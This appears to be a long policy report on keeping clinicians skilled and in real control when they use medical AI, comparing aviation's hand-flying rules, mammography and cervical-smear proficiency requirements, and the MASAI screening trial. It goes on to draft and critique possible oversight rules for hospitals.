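Not all of aviation's safeguards are compulsory, although medical authors often describe them as if they were. The main American requirements are in federal regulations. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* covers recent experience, LegalFix's *Proficiency checks* covers the tests that captains take, and eCFR's *Pilots* covers training for unusual situations. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the limits on autopilot use and the agency's advice on hand flying.

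| Measure | Minimum | Status | Must the pilot fly by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent experience | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days, in the aircraft or a simulator | Mandatory | The rule does not specify |
| Captains' proficiency checks | One every 12 months, plus a check or simulator course within the past six | Mandatory | For some of it; pilots may use automation for other parts |
| Training for unusual situations | Slow flight, false airspeed readings, and an instrument departure and arrival, in a simulator every 24 months | Mandatory | Yes |
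| Limit on autopilot after takeoff | No autopilot below 500 feet, unless the FAA has approved a lower height | Mandatory | Yes, briefly |
| Safety alert of January 2013 | None | Encouragement only | Airlines should promote it |

One weakness of the recent-experience rule for airline pilots is that a pilot might meet it while relying on automation. eCFR's *Recent flight experience*, the general rule for pilots in command, counts only takeoffs and landings in which the pilot alone handled the controls. An airline pilot whose recent experience lapses must make three takeoffs and landings under supervision, including one takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

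Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) report in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that the European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years. They cite guidance on the transition to "evidence-based training", so the figure may apply only to airlines that have adopted that scheme. Pilots may not spend all of those hours flying by hand.

None of these measures sets a minimum amount of hand flying on passenger flights beyond the first few hundred feet. A hospital that required its doctors to see a fixed share of real patients without AI would go further than aviation does.

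### What auditors found at nine airlines

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General visited nine randomly selected U.S. airlines between 2014 and 2015 and found that encouraging hand flying had produced uneven results. Two of the nine discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, but told the auditors that its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

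Only two airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that automation was on for 90 per cent of flying time, but they had no industry-wide data to confirm it. The agency had also not checked whether its safety alert had changed anything. One pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf said that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a test, to reduce the risk of a mistake.

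Pilots' own accounts were also unreliable. The auditors cite a Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 per cent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores on manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the 4 needed to meet the FAA's standard. A hospital that asked its doctors whether they still practised without AI could easily be misled in the same way.

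The audit predates the hand-flown simulator training that airlines had to adopt by 2019, so it may not describe American airlines now. A 2022 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that requirements on the use of cockpit automation still varied between countries.

It is hard to tell how much the rules on manual skill have contributed to safety. Ong and colleagues note that the death rate among airline passengers has halved every decade, but better aircraft and automation itself presumably account for much of the decline.

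### Five measures for hospitals

Ong and colleagues, who include eye specialists and airline safety staff, want clinicians to treat AI as a "digital copilot" while remaining in command. Their main evidence that doctors are losing skills because of AI is the Polish colonoscopy study, which cannot establish that the software caused the fall in detection. Their proposals could still be worth trying, partly because some would show whether skills are declining.

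The first suggestion is to measure how well clinicians perform without AI. Researchers test AI systems constantly but rarely test practising doctors, especially outside surgery. One exception is Britain's diabetic eye screening programme, which regularly measures the accuracy of the people who grade its images. Some cancer screening programmes also set quotas for how many images staff must read.

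A radiology department could do this twice a year with old scans whose diagnosis is known. But if a radiologist who normally finds 80 per cent of nodules reads 50 scans with one nodule each, chance alone could put her score between about 70 and 90 per cent. The test would reveal a large drop in one doctor's skill, but the department would have to pool results from many doctors to detect a drop of a few percentage points.

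The next measure is a minimum amount of unaided practice. An endoscopy unit, for example, might turn off its AI software for one patient list in ten. The results would also give the hospital a baseline for telling whether growing agreement between doctors and the AI came from better performance or from doctors deferring to it more.

The colonoscopy studies give this idea mixed support. At the Polish clinics, nearly half of diagnostic colonoscopies were still unaided after the software arrived, yet unaided detection fell. If the software caused that fall, a 10 per cent quota seems unlikely to have prevented it. The Japanese doctors also alternated between AI and unaided work, but did not get worse. Ong and colleagues call skill decay from automation "predictable and reversible" if institutions act on it, but they cite no study for this.

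For trainees, Ong and colleagues would put independent reasoning first and perhaps withhold AI until they had reached basic competence. A new doctor on a medical ward would take the history, examine the patient, write down a diagnosis and plan, and then discuss them with a senior doctor. She would get access to the AI once her supervisors were satisfied with her unaided work. One reason, according to Natali and colleagues, is that trainees develop judgement by working through increasingly difficult cases under supervision, and an AI that keeps supplying the answer may deprive them of that practice.

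Aviation offers some support for teaching manual skills first. Casner and colleagues stress that pilots keep their hand-eye skills only if they learned them well to begin with, and the 2016 audit describes an Airbus course for its A350 that devotes the first simulator session to manual flying. The medical evidence is thinner. Ong and colleagues cite research suggesting that people learn less deeply from language models than from finding things out themselves. But in the small Polish comparison by Orzeszko and colleagues, endoscopists who trained with AI later found more adenomas than those who trained without it.

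Ong and colleagues also propose simulations in which the AI fails. A group of emergency doctors might work through a dozen fictitious cases with a language model that gives wrong advice in three of them, then discuss when they trusted it and why. They could also rehearse one of aviation's "golden rules", which is that a pilot who no longer understands what the automation is doing must reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until she understands the situation again.

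Such exercises need to be unpredictable. In Casner's experiment, pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when instruments failed. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. A language model can be wrong in far more ways than an altimeter, so a doctor who has practised spotting a few kinds of error may still miss others.

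The last proposal is the "surprise break", an unannounced period without AI in a department that normally relies on it. For example, an endoscopy unit might switch off its polyp-detection software one morning. This would show whether the staff could work safely without it, and doctors couldn't prepare in advance. It would show little about any one doctor's skill, because she might see only six or eight patients that morning. It also wouldn't test whether she can spot a faulty AI, since she would know at once that the software was off. Ong and colleagues cite no hospital trial of such breaks.

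### Where the comparison with flying is weak

Ong and colleagues accept that patients vary biologically while aircraft are standardised, and that patients make their own decisions. They also acknowledge that aviation has central, well-funded safety bodies, while healthcare's equivalents may be fragmented or underfunded. They reply that they are offering principles to adapt to each setting rather than a blueprint.

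That answer is reasonable, but clinical skill is much harder to score because patients vary. An examiner can see immediately that a pilot is 300 feet too low. A doctor who sends home a patient with chest pain may not learn for weeks whether she was right, and a colleague might have made the same decision.

Medicine also has few simulators for diagnosis. Ong and colleagues mention drills in which eye surgeons rehearse a rare complication, but note that hospitals tend to run them ad hoc. The shortage matters less in specialties that work from images, because an old scan with a known outcome is a realistic test that puts nobody at risk. It matters more on a general ward, where much of the skill lies in deciding what to ask the patient and what to look for.

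The most serious difficulty is that switching the AI off to maintain a doctor's skills may give a patient a worse result, and that patient would gain nothing from the doctor's practice. Pilots choose quiet periods and good weather for hand flying, and they can usually turn the autopilot back on within seconds. But if the pooled colonoscopy trials are right, doctors working without AI will find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 100, though the difference may be smaller in routine practice.

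Ong and colleagues do not discuss this loss directly. Their account of aviation suggests choosing low-risk cases for practice without AI. Many specialties could also avoid most of the loss through cognitive forcing, which delays the AI's output instead of removing it. A radiologist could read a scan unaided, then look again at anything she had missed that the software marked. She would get the practice, and the patient would still benefit from the AI, but she might search less carefully if she knew a second check was coming.

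Some unaided skills may also not be worth keeping. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the technology can deal with many of those complications. His experience is a good argument against preserving every old skill, but surgeons had to operate for years before the technology improved, and they could not have known which skills would become unnecessary.

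### What hospitals already do by choice

A few American hospitals have begun to set their own rules. Sam Amirfar, chief medical and information officer at the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York, requires staff throughout the hospital to be able to do a task without AI before they may use AI for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*.

Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, as Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. Its head of academic programmes has warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, describes other hospitals adding safeguards to protect doctors' skills and independent judgement. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said at the conference Tanner covered that part of his job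 is working out "what are the skills that we need to retain".

Medical schools have focused more on teaching students about AI. Ong and colleagues report that some organisations have started to define the basic AI knowledge doctors need, but with little consistency or uptake so far.

Brooklyn's condition comes closest to what aviation requires, but it applies only when someone starts using a tool. A doctor who could read chest X-rays unaided on the day she first used the software would satisfy it, even if she could no longer do so three years later. An airline captain would have to pass at least three proficiency checks in that time.

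## Reading quotas and skill tests for mammography and cervical smears

Brooklyn's rule is voluntary and applies only once, but the law already requires people in a few medical jobs to keep up their skills. American doctors who read mammograms, X-rays that can reveal breast cancer, must read a minimum number every two years. People who examine cervical smears in American laboratories must pass a test every year. England's breast screening programme expects its readers to read many more mammograms than American law requires, and also gives them test cases. AI can now do some of this reading, which could make the quotas harder to meet.

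### How American law keeps mammogram readers in practice

Congress passed the Mammography Quality Standards Act in 1992 because the quality of mammography varied widely between clinics. Practice matters in reading screening mammograms because a doctor sees only a handful of cancers among hundreds of normal images.

The Act lets the FDA regulate doctors' skill, a power it lacks under device law. A clinic needs a certificate to perform mammography and can lose it if its doctors do not meet the agency's requirements, so the FDA can enforce a standard for doctors without licensing them.

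eCFR's *Quality standards* sets out the requirements. Before a doctor reads mammograms alone, she needs a state licence, a suitable specialist certificate or three months' training, and 60 hours of education in mammography. She must also read 240 examinations under direct supervision, normally within six months. After that, she must read at least 960 examinations in every 24 months and complete 15 hours of further education in every 36.

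A doctor who reads too few mammography examinations must stop reading them alone. To start again, she must read 240 under supervision, or enough to bring her total to 960 if that is fewer. A doctor who had read 900 would need only 60 more. The supervisor must discuss each examination with her and confirm the diagnosis.

According to the FDA's guide for small clinics, *Mammography Quality Standards Act and Regulation Amendments* (2024), inspectors visit every clinic at least once a year and check its staff records. The reading quota is easy to enforce because inspectors only have to count readings. If a clinic breaks the rules, the FDA can seek a fine or suspend or revoke its certificate.

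But the quota does not measure how well a doctor reads mammograms. Since September 2024, each clinic has also had to calculate three figures for every doctor: the share of positive results that turn out to be cancer, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, and the share of women called back for more images. Inspectors check that the clinic has calculated them, but the FDA does not expect inspectors to record the results, and there is no minimum score.

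A doctor who reads the minimum number of mammograms would produce very little data on her accuracy anyway. If six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, she will see about three cancers a year, and missing one could simply be bad luck.

### Higher volumes and test cases in England

Under the English programme's guidance, *Breast screening*, each reader should report at least 5,000 cases a year, of which at least 4,000 must come from screening. At the same cancer rate, such a reader would see about 30 cancers a year. Two people must read every mammogram, and if they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides whether to call the woman back. Each reader should be the first to read at least 1,500 of their cases, although a later passage in the guidance gives this minimum as 1,000.

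Readers, who may be radiographers as well as doctors, must also take part in an external testing scheme. The main one is PERFORMS, a set of difficult cases designed to challenge experienced readers. A test set gives results immediately, whereas a cancer missed in the clinic may not be discovered for years. Every year, the programme compares each reader's test results with their real results.

The English guidance does not set a pass mark or an automatic suspension for poor readers. They review their results with the director of screening, and a few may need retraining. These consequences are milder than the penalty American doctors face for reading too few mammograms.

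### The yearly test and daily limit for cervical smears

The American rules for cervical smears followed a 1987 report in the *Wall Street Journal* that overworked laboratory staff, some of them paid per slide, had missed cervical cancers. Congress responded the next year with a law that called for a limit on workload and a test of each person's accuracy.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), everyone who examines smears must take a yearly test in which they classify ten slides within two hours. Anyone who scores below 90 per cent takes a second ten-slide test. If she fails again, her laboratory must retrain her and have someone else re-examine her smears until she passes a 20-slide test. If she fails that too, she must stop examining smears immediately. She can return only after completing at least 35 hours of further education and passing another 20-slide test.

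The daily limit is 100 slides, which allows just under five minutes each over an eight-hour day. Supervisors must set a personal limit for each screener based on the screener's performance and review it every six months. In August 2026, New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), proposed a limit of 80 cervical slides a day.

| | US mammograms | English breast screening | US cervical smears |
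|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | At least 960 in 24 months | At least 5,000 a year | At most 100 slides a day |
| Test of accuracy | None, but clinics audit each doctor's results | Yearly audit and external test cases | Ten slides a year, 90% to pass |
| If someone falls short | Supervised reading before she works alone again | Review and possibly retraining | Retests and retraining, then a ban until she passes |

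A minimum keeps people in practice, while a maximum gives them time to look properly. Doctors who oversee AI need both.

### Whether volume and testing improve accuracy

The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* reports that most countries require between 2,000 and 5,000 mammogram readings a year, and that studies find a minimum of 3,000 has the biggest effect on accuracy. The American minimum works out at 480 a year.

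Cheung, Press and colleagues (2021), in *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes*, examined three years of English readers' records. Those who read more mammograms called back a smaller share of women and found cancer at about the same rate, so more practice seems mainly to reduce false alarms. This does not prove that raising a reader's quota would improve her performance, since programmes may give more work to readers who are already skilled. The study also provides little evidence about the American minimum, because few English readers read so few mammograms.

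It is harder to tell whether the skill test for cervical smears has improved accuracy. Nationwide testing began only in 2005, and every laboratory had to take part, so there was no untested group for comparison. Pathologists' organisations have long criticised the test. In 2008, the House of Representatives passed a bill to replace it with continuing education, but it did not become law.

One problem is that the test differs from the job. A screener has 12 minutes for each test slide, more than twice the time she has per slide on a full working day. The Code of Federal Regulations requires each set to include at least one slide from every diagnostic category, so she knows that at least one slide shows something serious. In ordinary work, she has to stay alert through long runs of normal slides.

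Ten slides are also too few to separate good screeners from weak ones. If all errors counted equally, a screener who classified 90 per cent of slides correctly would have a 26 per cent chance of failing the first test. One who classified 80 per cent correctly would have a 38 per cent chance of passing it, and a 69 per cent chance of passing at least one of the three tests before a ban. The actual scoring penalises a missed cancer more heavily, but this cannot make up for the small sample.

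A yearly test may still catch someone who has become very inaccurate, and it gives everyone a reason to keep studying.

### Fewer human readings in Sweden

The best evidence that AI can replace some human readings comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported its main results in January. According to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022 either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI estimated each woman's risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read her mammogram. It also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

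The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Some grow quickly after a clear mammogram, but others are cancers that the readers missed.

| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | about 6.4 | about 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
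| Sensitivity (cancers detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44 per cent less screen reading, according to an earlier analysis of the trial cited in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the interval cancer result as a 12 per cent reduction. But the rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The sounder conclusion is that AI screening was no worse on this measure, which is what the researchers set out to test.

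The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, but it came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. Some of these might never have caused harm, and only longer follow-up can show how many. Even so, the trial is strong evidence that a programme can safely drop many second readings. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test dropping the first reading.

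Other studies replaced a reader with AI altogether, though mostly on old mammograms. RSNA's *AI as a second reader in mammography* describes a Danish analysis of more than 249,000 mammograms. Using AI in place of the first reader cut human readings by 48.8 per cent and found as many cancers. Using it in place of the second saved almost as much work but lowered sensitivity by 1.5 percentage points. MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* reports that, in an NHS analysis of 115,973 scans, using AI as the second reader raised detection from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women. These analyses cannot fully show how radiologists would behave if they knew that the only other reader was an AI.

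In a *Lancet* news release quoted by AJMC (2026), Jessie Gommers, the MASAI paper's lead author, said that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks. This would help where radiologists are scarce, but those other tasks may give them no practice in reading mammograms.

### Too few readings to go round

Suppose an English service screens 50,000 women a year. Double reading produces 100,000 readings, enough for 20 people to do 5,000 each. If AI cut this by 44 per cent, as in Sweden, 56,000 readings would remain, enough for 11 people at that rate. The service could let nine people stop reading, or keep all 20 reading, at 2,800 each, well below the English minimum.

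The first option leaves fewer people who could take over if the AI failed. If the service had to return to double reading, 11 people would each have to do more than 9,000 readings a year. The second option keeps more readers but gives each one less practice, which would most likely lead to more false alarms if the English study is a good guide.

The quota for first readings, taken literally, could also become impossible to meet. If AI took the first reading, as in the more accurate of the two Danish arrangements, no human would be a first reader in the ordinary sense. To comply, a service might have AI replace the second reader instead, even if that meant missing more cancers.

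The number of readings may understate how much practice radiologists get. In the MASAI trial, the second readings went to the women at highest risk. If almost all the cancers received two readings, radiologists using AI saw roughly twice as many cancers per 100 readings as those in the standard group. They may have learned more from each hour of work, although they usually had the AI's help in finding those cancers. They also saw fewer normal mammograms, from which readers probably learn when not to call someone back.

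England has not had to resolve this yet. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study* reported that the UK National Screening Committee considered the evidence for AI not strong enough for use in the NHS programme. American clinics face less of a conflict because one doctor usually reads each mammogram and the minimum is low. Their doctors would lose readings mainly if AI cleared women by itself, as the autonomous retinal test does with its patients. A Spanish trial of 31,301 women has examined this for low-risk mammograms, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software.

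### Whether a reading with AI counts

Under the American rule, a doctor must have "interpreted or multi-read" 960 examinations, but that wording does not require her to work without AI. Innolitics describes one authorised product, MammoScreen 4, as software that assists a radiologist while she interprets the mammogram. Because she still interprets the image herself, the reading almost certainly counts. A doctor could therefore meet the quota for years without reading any mammograms unaided, much as an airline pilot might meet the recent-experience rule while relying on automation.

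If AI alone cleared a mammogram, the examination would not count toward any physician's reading quota. It would not qualify as a multi-reading either, because the FDA defines that as two or more physicians interpreting the same mammogram.

The FDA's 2024 guide answers detailed questions about the quota, but the answers do not address AI. The English volume requirements do not distinguish between aided and unaided readings. The closest FDA rule concerns image storage. When it updated the mammography regulations, the FDA (2023) explained that clinics must be able to display stored images without the marks added by detection software, because those marks can hide part of the picture. Every clinic must therefore keep images that a doctor could read unaided, but no rule requires doctors to read them that way.

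Regulators have set daily limits for screeners who read cervical smears with machines that scan each slide and pick out the areas to look at. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that when the FDA approved the first such machine in 2003, it set a limit of 200 slides a day, twice the ordinary maximum. It set a limit of 170 for another machine. Regulators later clarified that a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the areas the machine selected, as one if she examines the whole slide, and as one and a half if she does both.

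That method counts checking a machine's selection as less work than a full examination. By the same reasoning, a doctor would get less credit towards a minimum quota for a reading in which the AI did much of the searching. But the smear rule measures effort, and nobody has established how much practice a reading with AI provides. A radiologist who searches the whole image before looking at the AI's marks may get as much practice as she would without AI.

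### If only unaided readings counted

Suppose the FDA changed its rule to count only unaided readings, and a clinic showed its doctors the AI's marks from the start on every mammogram. A radiologist there might read 2,000 mammograms a year and have none that counted. Within two years, she would have to stop reading alone and requalify under supervision. Her colleagues would be in the same position, so the clinic might have nobody qualified to supervise her.

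The clinic could avoid this by turning the AI off for some patients, but in the MASAI trial, standard reading found about 14 fewer cancers per 10,000 women than reading with AI. Cognitive forcing, in which doctors record their own findings before seeing the AI's marks, would be better. The software could log when each step happened so that an inspector could verify the count.

Doctors could also meet such a quota by reading old mammograms. The FDA generally counts these readings if another doctor made the original interpretation. At two minutes each, 480 old mammograms would take 16 hours a year, which seems manageable. The English minimum of 5,000 would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. A clinic could choose old cases with known outcomes and include more cancers than doctors normally see, giving them more practice and immediate feedback from far fewer readings.

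## How the two requirements could be written into rules

European law requires "effective" oversight and "necessary" competence, which inspectors cannot count the way they can count mammogram readings. A rule on medical AI therefore has to turn each requirement into something that a hospital can do and an outsider can check.

### What an oversight rule has to settle

Software that measures the heart's ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, shows how many choices this involves. Doctors use the measurement to decide, for instance, whether a patient can continue chemotherapy that may damage the heart. In *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, Bennett, Wild and colleagues (2026) note that different people's measurements can vary by up to 14 per cent in either direction,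 and that a misjudgement can delay cancer treatment unnecessarily. Most up-to-date ultrasound machines take such measurements automatically.

Rule-makers must decide which AI outputs a person has to review. The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025) wants a licensed physician to review all of them before they shape a patient's care. One heart scan can produce dozens of measurements, and a doctor who has to confirm every one will probably confirm most of them without looking. In the same statement, the WMA accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, which is hard to reconcile with reviewing every output.

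A better approach is to match the review to the risk. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license American doctors, says in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that scrutiny should increase as a tool's function comes closer to practising medicine. For the heart software, a rule might require review whenever the figure is low enough to change treatment. That would miss patients with failing hearts whose figure the software wrongly reports as normal, so a rule that uses the AI's own output to trigger a review should also require review of a random sample of the reassuring results.

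The reviewer does not always need to be a physician. In many clinics, a specialist who is not a physician performs heart scans all day and may be better at spotting a bad measurement than a physician who seldom takes measurements. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the American Medical Association now wants regulations that require any use of AI in healthcare to be "physician-led". A hospital might claim to meet that requirement because a physician chairs its AI committee. A more useful rule would require the reviewer to be someone the hospital has already approved to do the same task without AI.

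How much she must know about the software is disputed. In its policy, FSMB expects physicians to be knowledgeable about a tool's design and training data. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a society for people who work with health data, doubts that clinicians can meet such expectations, because they trained in medicine, not computing. In its *Proposed Policy Positions*, AMIA asks instead for labels like those on drugs, with indications and contraindications. A label for the heart software might warn against relying on it when the images are poor, which would help a reviewer more than a description of the model's architecture. Bennett and colleagues report that AI tools need more corrections on such images and take longer to use.

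None of these documents sets a minimum time for review. Bennett and colleagues observe that many British centres already have some automation and still book 45 to 60 minutes for each heart scan. If a hospital cut this to 30 minutes because the software measures faster, staff would have less time to check the measurements. A fixed minimum would be easy to enforce but would prevent hospitals from saving time when it was safe to do so. A rule could instead let a hospital shorten appointments once it had shown that staff still caught the software's errors at the faster pace.

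The reviewer also needs to be able to disagree without risking her job. A California bill, AB 2575, offers a model. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the 23 April version would stop employers from retaliating against a worker based "solely" on her overriding a decision support system or relying on one. Protecting both is sensible, since punishing either would push staff towards the other. But "solely" weakens the protection, because an employer could cite the override together with a complaint about slow work.

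Paperwork can also push reviewers towards agreement. Under FSMB's policy, a physician who departs from the AI's advice should document her reason, while one who follows it should be "prepared to provide a rationale". In both cases, the record should reflect how she used the output. But a tired doctor has a reason to agree if disagreeing takes three minutes of typing and agreeing takes one click. A rule could require one line of explanation whether the doctor agrees or disagrees.

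Whether review should come before or after the AI acts depends on how soon an error could do harm and whether anyone could undo it. A wrong ejection fraction might lead a doctor to stop a patient's chemotherapy, and waiting a few hours for review usually does little harm, so review should come first. A reminder for a routine appointment can safely go out before anyone checks it.

Finally, the rule needs a measure of success. The WMA wants hospitals to track AI recommendations and how they relate to final decisions. That is useful, but a low override rate could mean that the software is very good or that clinicians aren't checking its recommendations. To tell these apart, the hospital needs some cases with known answers to check whether clinicians and the AI together do at least as well as either alone.

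### What a check at the bedside misses

A reviewer who sees one patient at a time cannot see many faults. AMIA's proposal, which the society has not yet adopted, distinguishes four "loops" in which people can influence an AI system.

In the familiar clinical loop, someone receives an output and accepts, changes or rejects it. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help shape the tool. If the heart software shows only a number, even a careful cardiologist cannot see that it has traced the wall of the heart in the wrong place. A designer could solve this by displaying the outline.

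The governance loop covers who approves a tool, for which patients and on what evidence. Suppose a hospital buys the heart software for adults and a manager later switches it on in the children's clinic. The doctors there may review every result carefully, but nobody has asked whether the software works on children's hearts.

The learning loop covers monitoring and updates. Suppose an update makes the software read every patient four points too low. A cardiologist who sees 54 per cent instead of 58 has no reason to object, because two careful people could easily differ by that much. But the hospital could detect the shift by comparing average readings from before and after the update. If readings typically vary between patients by about 10 points around the average, about 100 scans from each period would give it an 80 per cent chance of doing so, provided the two groups of patients were similar.

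AMIA calls all four loops "human-in-the-loop", which is risky wording for a law. A person stands between the output and the patient only in the clinical loop. If a statute required a human in the loop and adopted AMIA's definition, a company could argue that a committee's approval of the tool was enough. The law should list the duties for each loop separately.

### A sample clause on oversight

The following clause is the author's illustration and comes from no existing law:

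> A hospital may use an AI system for a listed decision only if a clinician reviews its output before anyone acts on it. The clinician must be qualified to make that decision without the system, and must have the patient's original data, enough time to examine them, and authority to reject the output without anyone's approval. Each year, an outside body must test clinicians on past cases, including some that the system got wrong, to check whether those using the system are at least as accurate as those working without it. If those using it are less accurate, the hospital must change how it uses the system or stop using it.

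A hospital could escape the clause by relabelling the product. A program that "summarises the record" may influence a diagnosis as much as one that suggests a diagnosis. The list should therefore describe what staff do with the output, whatever the seller calls the product.

A hospital could evade the yearly test even more easily by keeping it small, because a small test almost never finds a significant difference. If the hospital instead had to rule out a loss of more than five percentage points, and its clinicians were right 80 per cent of the time, it would need about 1,000 readings with the AI and 1,000 without, or 50 of each from 20 clinicians. A small hospital would have to pool its results with others.

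Clinicians may also try harder when they know someone is testing them. To prevent this with images, the outside body could mix old cases into the day's work, though staff would have to keep the test results out of real patients' records. The test should run at the hospital's normal pace, which would also show whether clinicians actually have "enough time".

Another weakness of the clause is harder to fix. Because the test deliberately includes many of the AI's errors, it cannot show whether review makes a very accurate AI's results worse. Finding that out requires a separate sample in which errors are as rare as in ordinary work. If review does more harm than good, the hospital should be able to apply for permission to review fewer cases, but the clause as written does not allow this.

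### Which skills are worth protecting

Some skills may not need a rule. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) compare medical AI with the calculator, which they say freed mathematicians for harder problems. They expect doctors to move in the same way towards complex reasoning, communication with patients and the supervision of AI. Open surgery gives this argument some support, since the surgeon Nabil Chehade says his younger colleagues no longer need it.

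Oettl and colleagues also argue that concern about deskilling becomes legitimate only once AI fully automates a task, which in medicine is still far off. For oversight, however, the clinician's skill seems to matter most while the AI is an assistant, because she has to judge its output in every case. Once a system works alone and has proved reliable, she needs the skill mainly as a backup. Oettl and colleagues themselves write that validating AI demands deep medical knowledge, and they consider never-skilling a greater long-term threat than deskilling.

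The comparison with a calculator also makes medical AI look more reliable than it is. A working calculator does not give plausible wrong answers, but medical AI can be wrong without warning. It can also be unavailable. At the conference that Tanner covered, Eric Poon of Duke Health said that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". The patients whom Bennett and colleagues consulted wanted staff to stay competent for both situations. The American College of Physicians has also warned against letting dependence on AI undermine doctors' abilities, according to ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* (2026).

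A regulator could choose which skills to protect by asking what would happen to a patient if the AI were wrong or switched off and nobody present had the skill. If the patient would be seriously harmed before anyone else could help, the skill deserves protection. The case is stronger if the skill takes months to rebuild, and weaker if a second machine or a specialist elsewhere could do the job. The regulator should then compare the benefit of protecting the skill with the burden that maintaining it would place on other patients.

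The test should also specify who needs the skill. Each person who signs off an AI's output must be able to recognise its mistakes if the AI is to be checked in every case. But a hospital may need only a few people who can still do the task by hand when the AI breaks down.

| Skill | If the technology is wrong | If it is unavailable | Who should keep the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting polyps in colonoscopy | The doctor may be the only person who could find a missed polyp | The clinic can often postpone the examination | Every doctor who uses the software |
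| Opening the abdomen in an emergency | A surgeon may have to take over at once | The patient may not survive a transfer | Enough surgeons for one always to be on call |
| Measuring ejection fraction by hand | A trained eye can spot a badly traced outline | A colleague can usually measure it later that day | A few people, though everyone who signs reports must be able to judge an outline |
| Writing up a consultation | The clinician can correct it from memory if she reads it promptly | She writes the notes herself, more slowly | No special rule needed |

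The WMA comes closest to proposing a rule of this kind. It says that delegating tasks to AI must not erode the skills clinicians need to provide safety-critical care, or to continue care when AI is unavailable or unreliable. It asks healthcare organisations to support this through simulation, periodic skills maintenance and written procedures for working without the AI. But it does not specify which skills are safety-critical, how often clinicians should practise or what should happen to a clinician who has lost a skill.

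### How many procedures it takes to detect a decline

Measuring skill is hardest when the evidence comes from ordinary patients. At the Polish clinics, unaided adenoma detection fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The number of unaided colonoscopies needed in each period to detect such a fall is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance, or "power", of detecting a real fall of that size. With *p*₁ = 0.284 and *p*₂ = 0.224, the answer is about 820 before and 820 after.

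All 19 Polish endoscopists together did roughly 820 colonoscopies in the three months before the software was introduced. Each averaged about 42, so one of them would need almost five years to reach 820, and another five for the comparison period. A doctor who did only 50 unaided colonoscopies a year would need more than 16 years for each period. By then her skill might have fallen and recovered, and her patients would have changed.

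A hospital could reasonably monitor one doctor this way only for a collapse in her detection rate. If the rate halved, from 28.4 to 14.2 per cent, about 126 colonoscopies in each period would be enough to detect the drop. Testing for smaller changes would produce too many false accusations. If a hospital compared 20 doctors whose skill had not changed, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them appeared significantly worse.

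A fall like the Polish one would be easier to detect across a department than in one doctor. If 20 doctors each did 50 unaided colonoscopies a year, the total of 1,000 would be enough to detect it from one year to the next. But the formula treats every colonoscopy as independent, and results from the same doctor tend to be similar, so the number needed could be higher. For individual doctors, a test using recorded examinations with known polyps would give more information per hour, but it would not measure how well they move the camera.

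### What unaided practice costs patients

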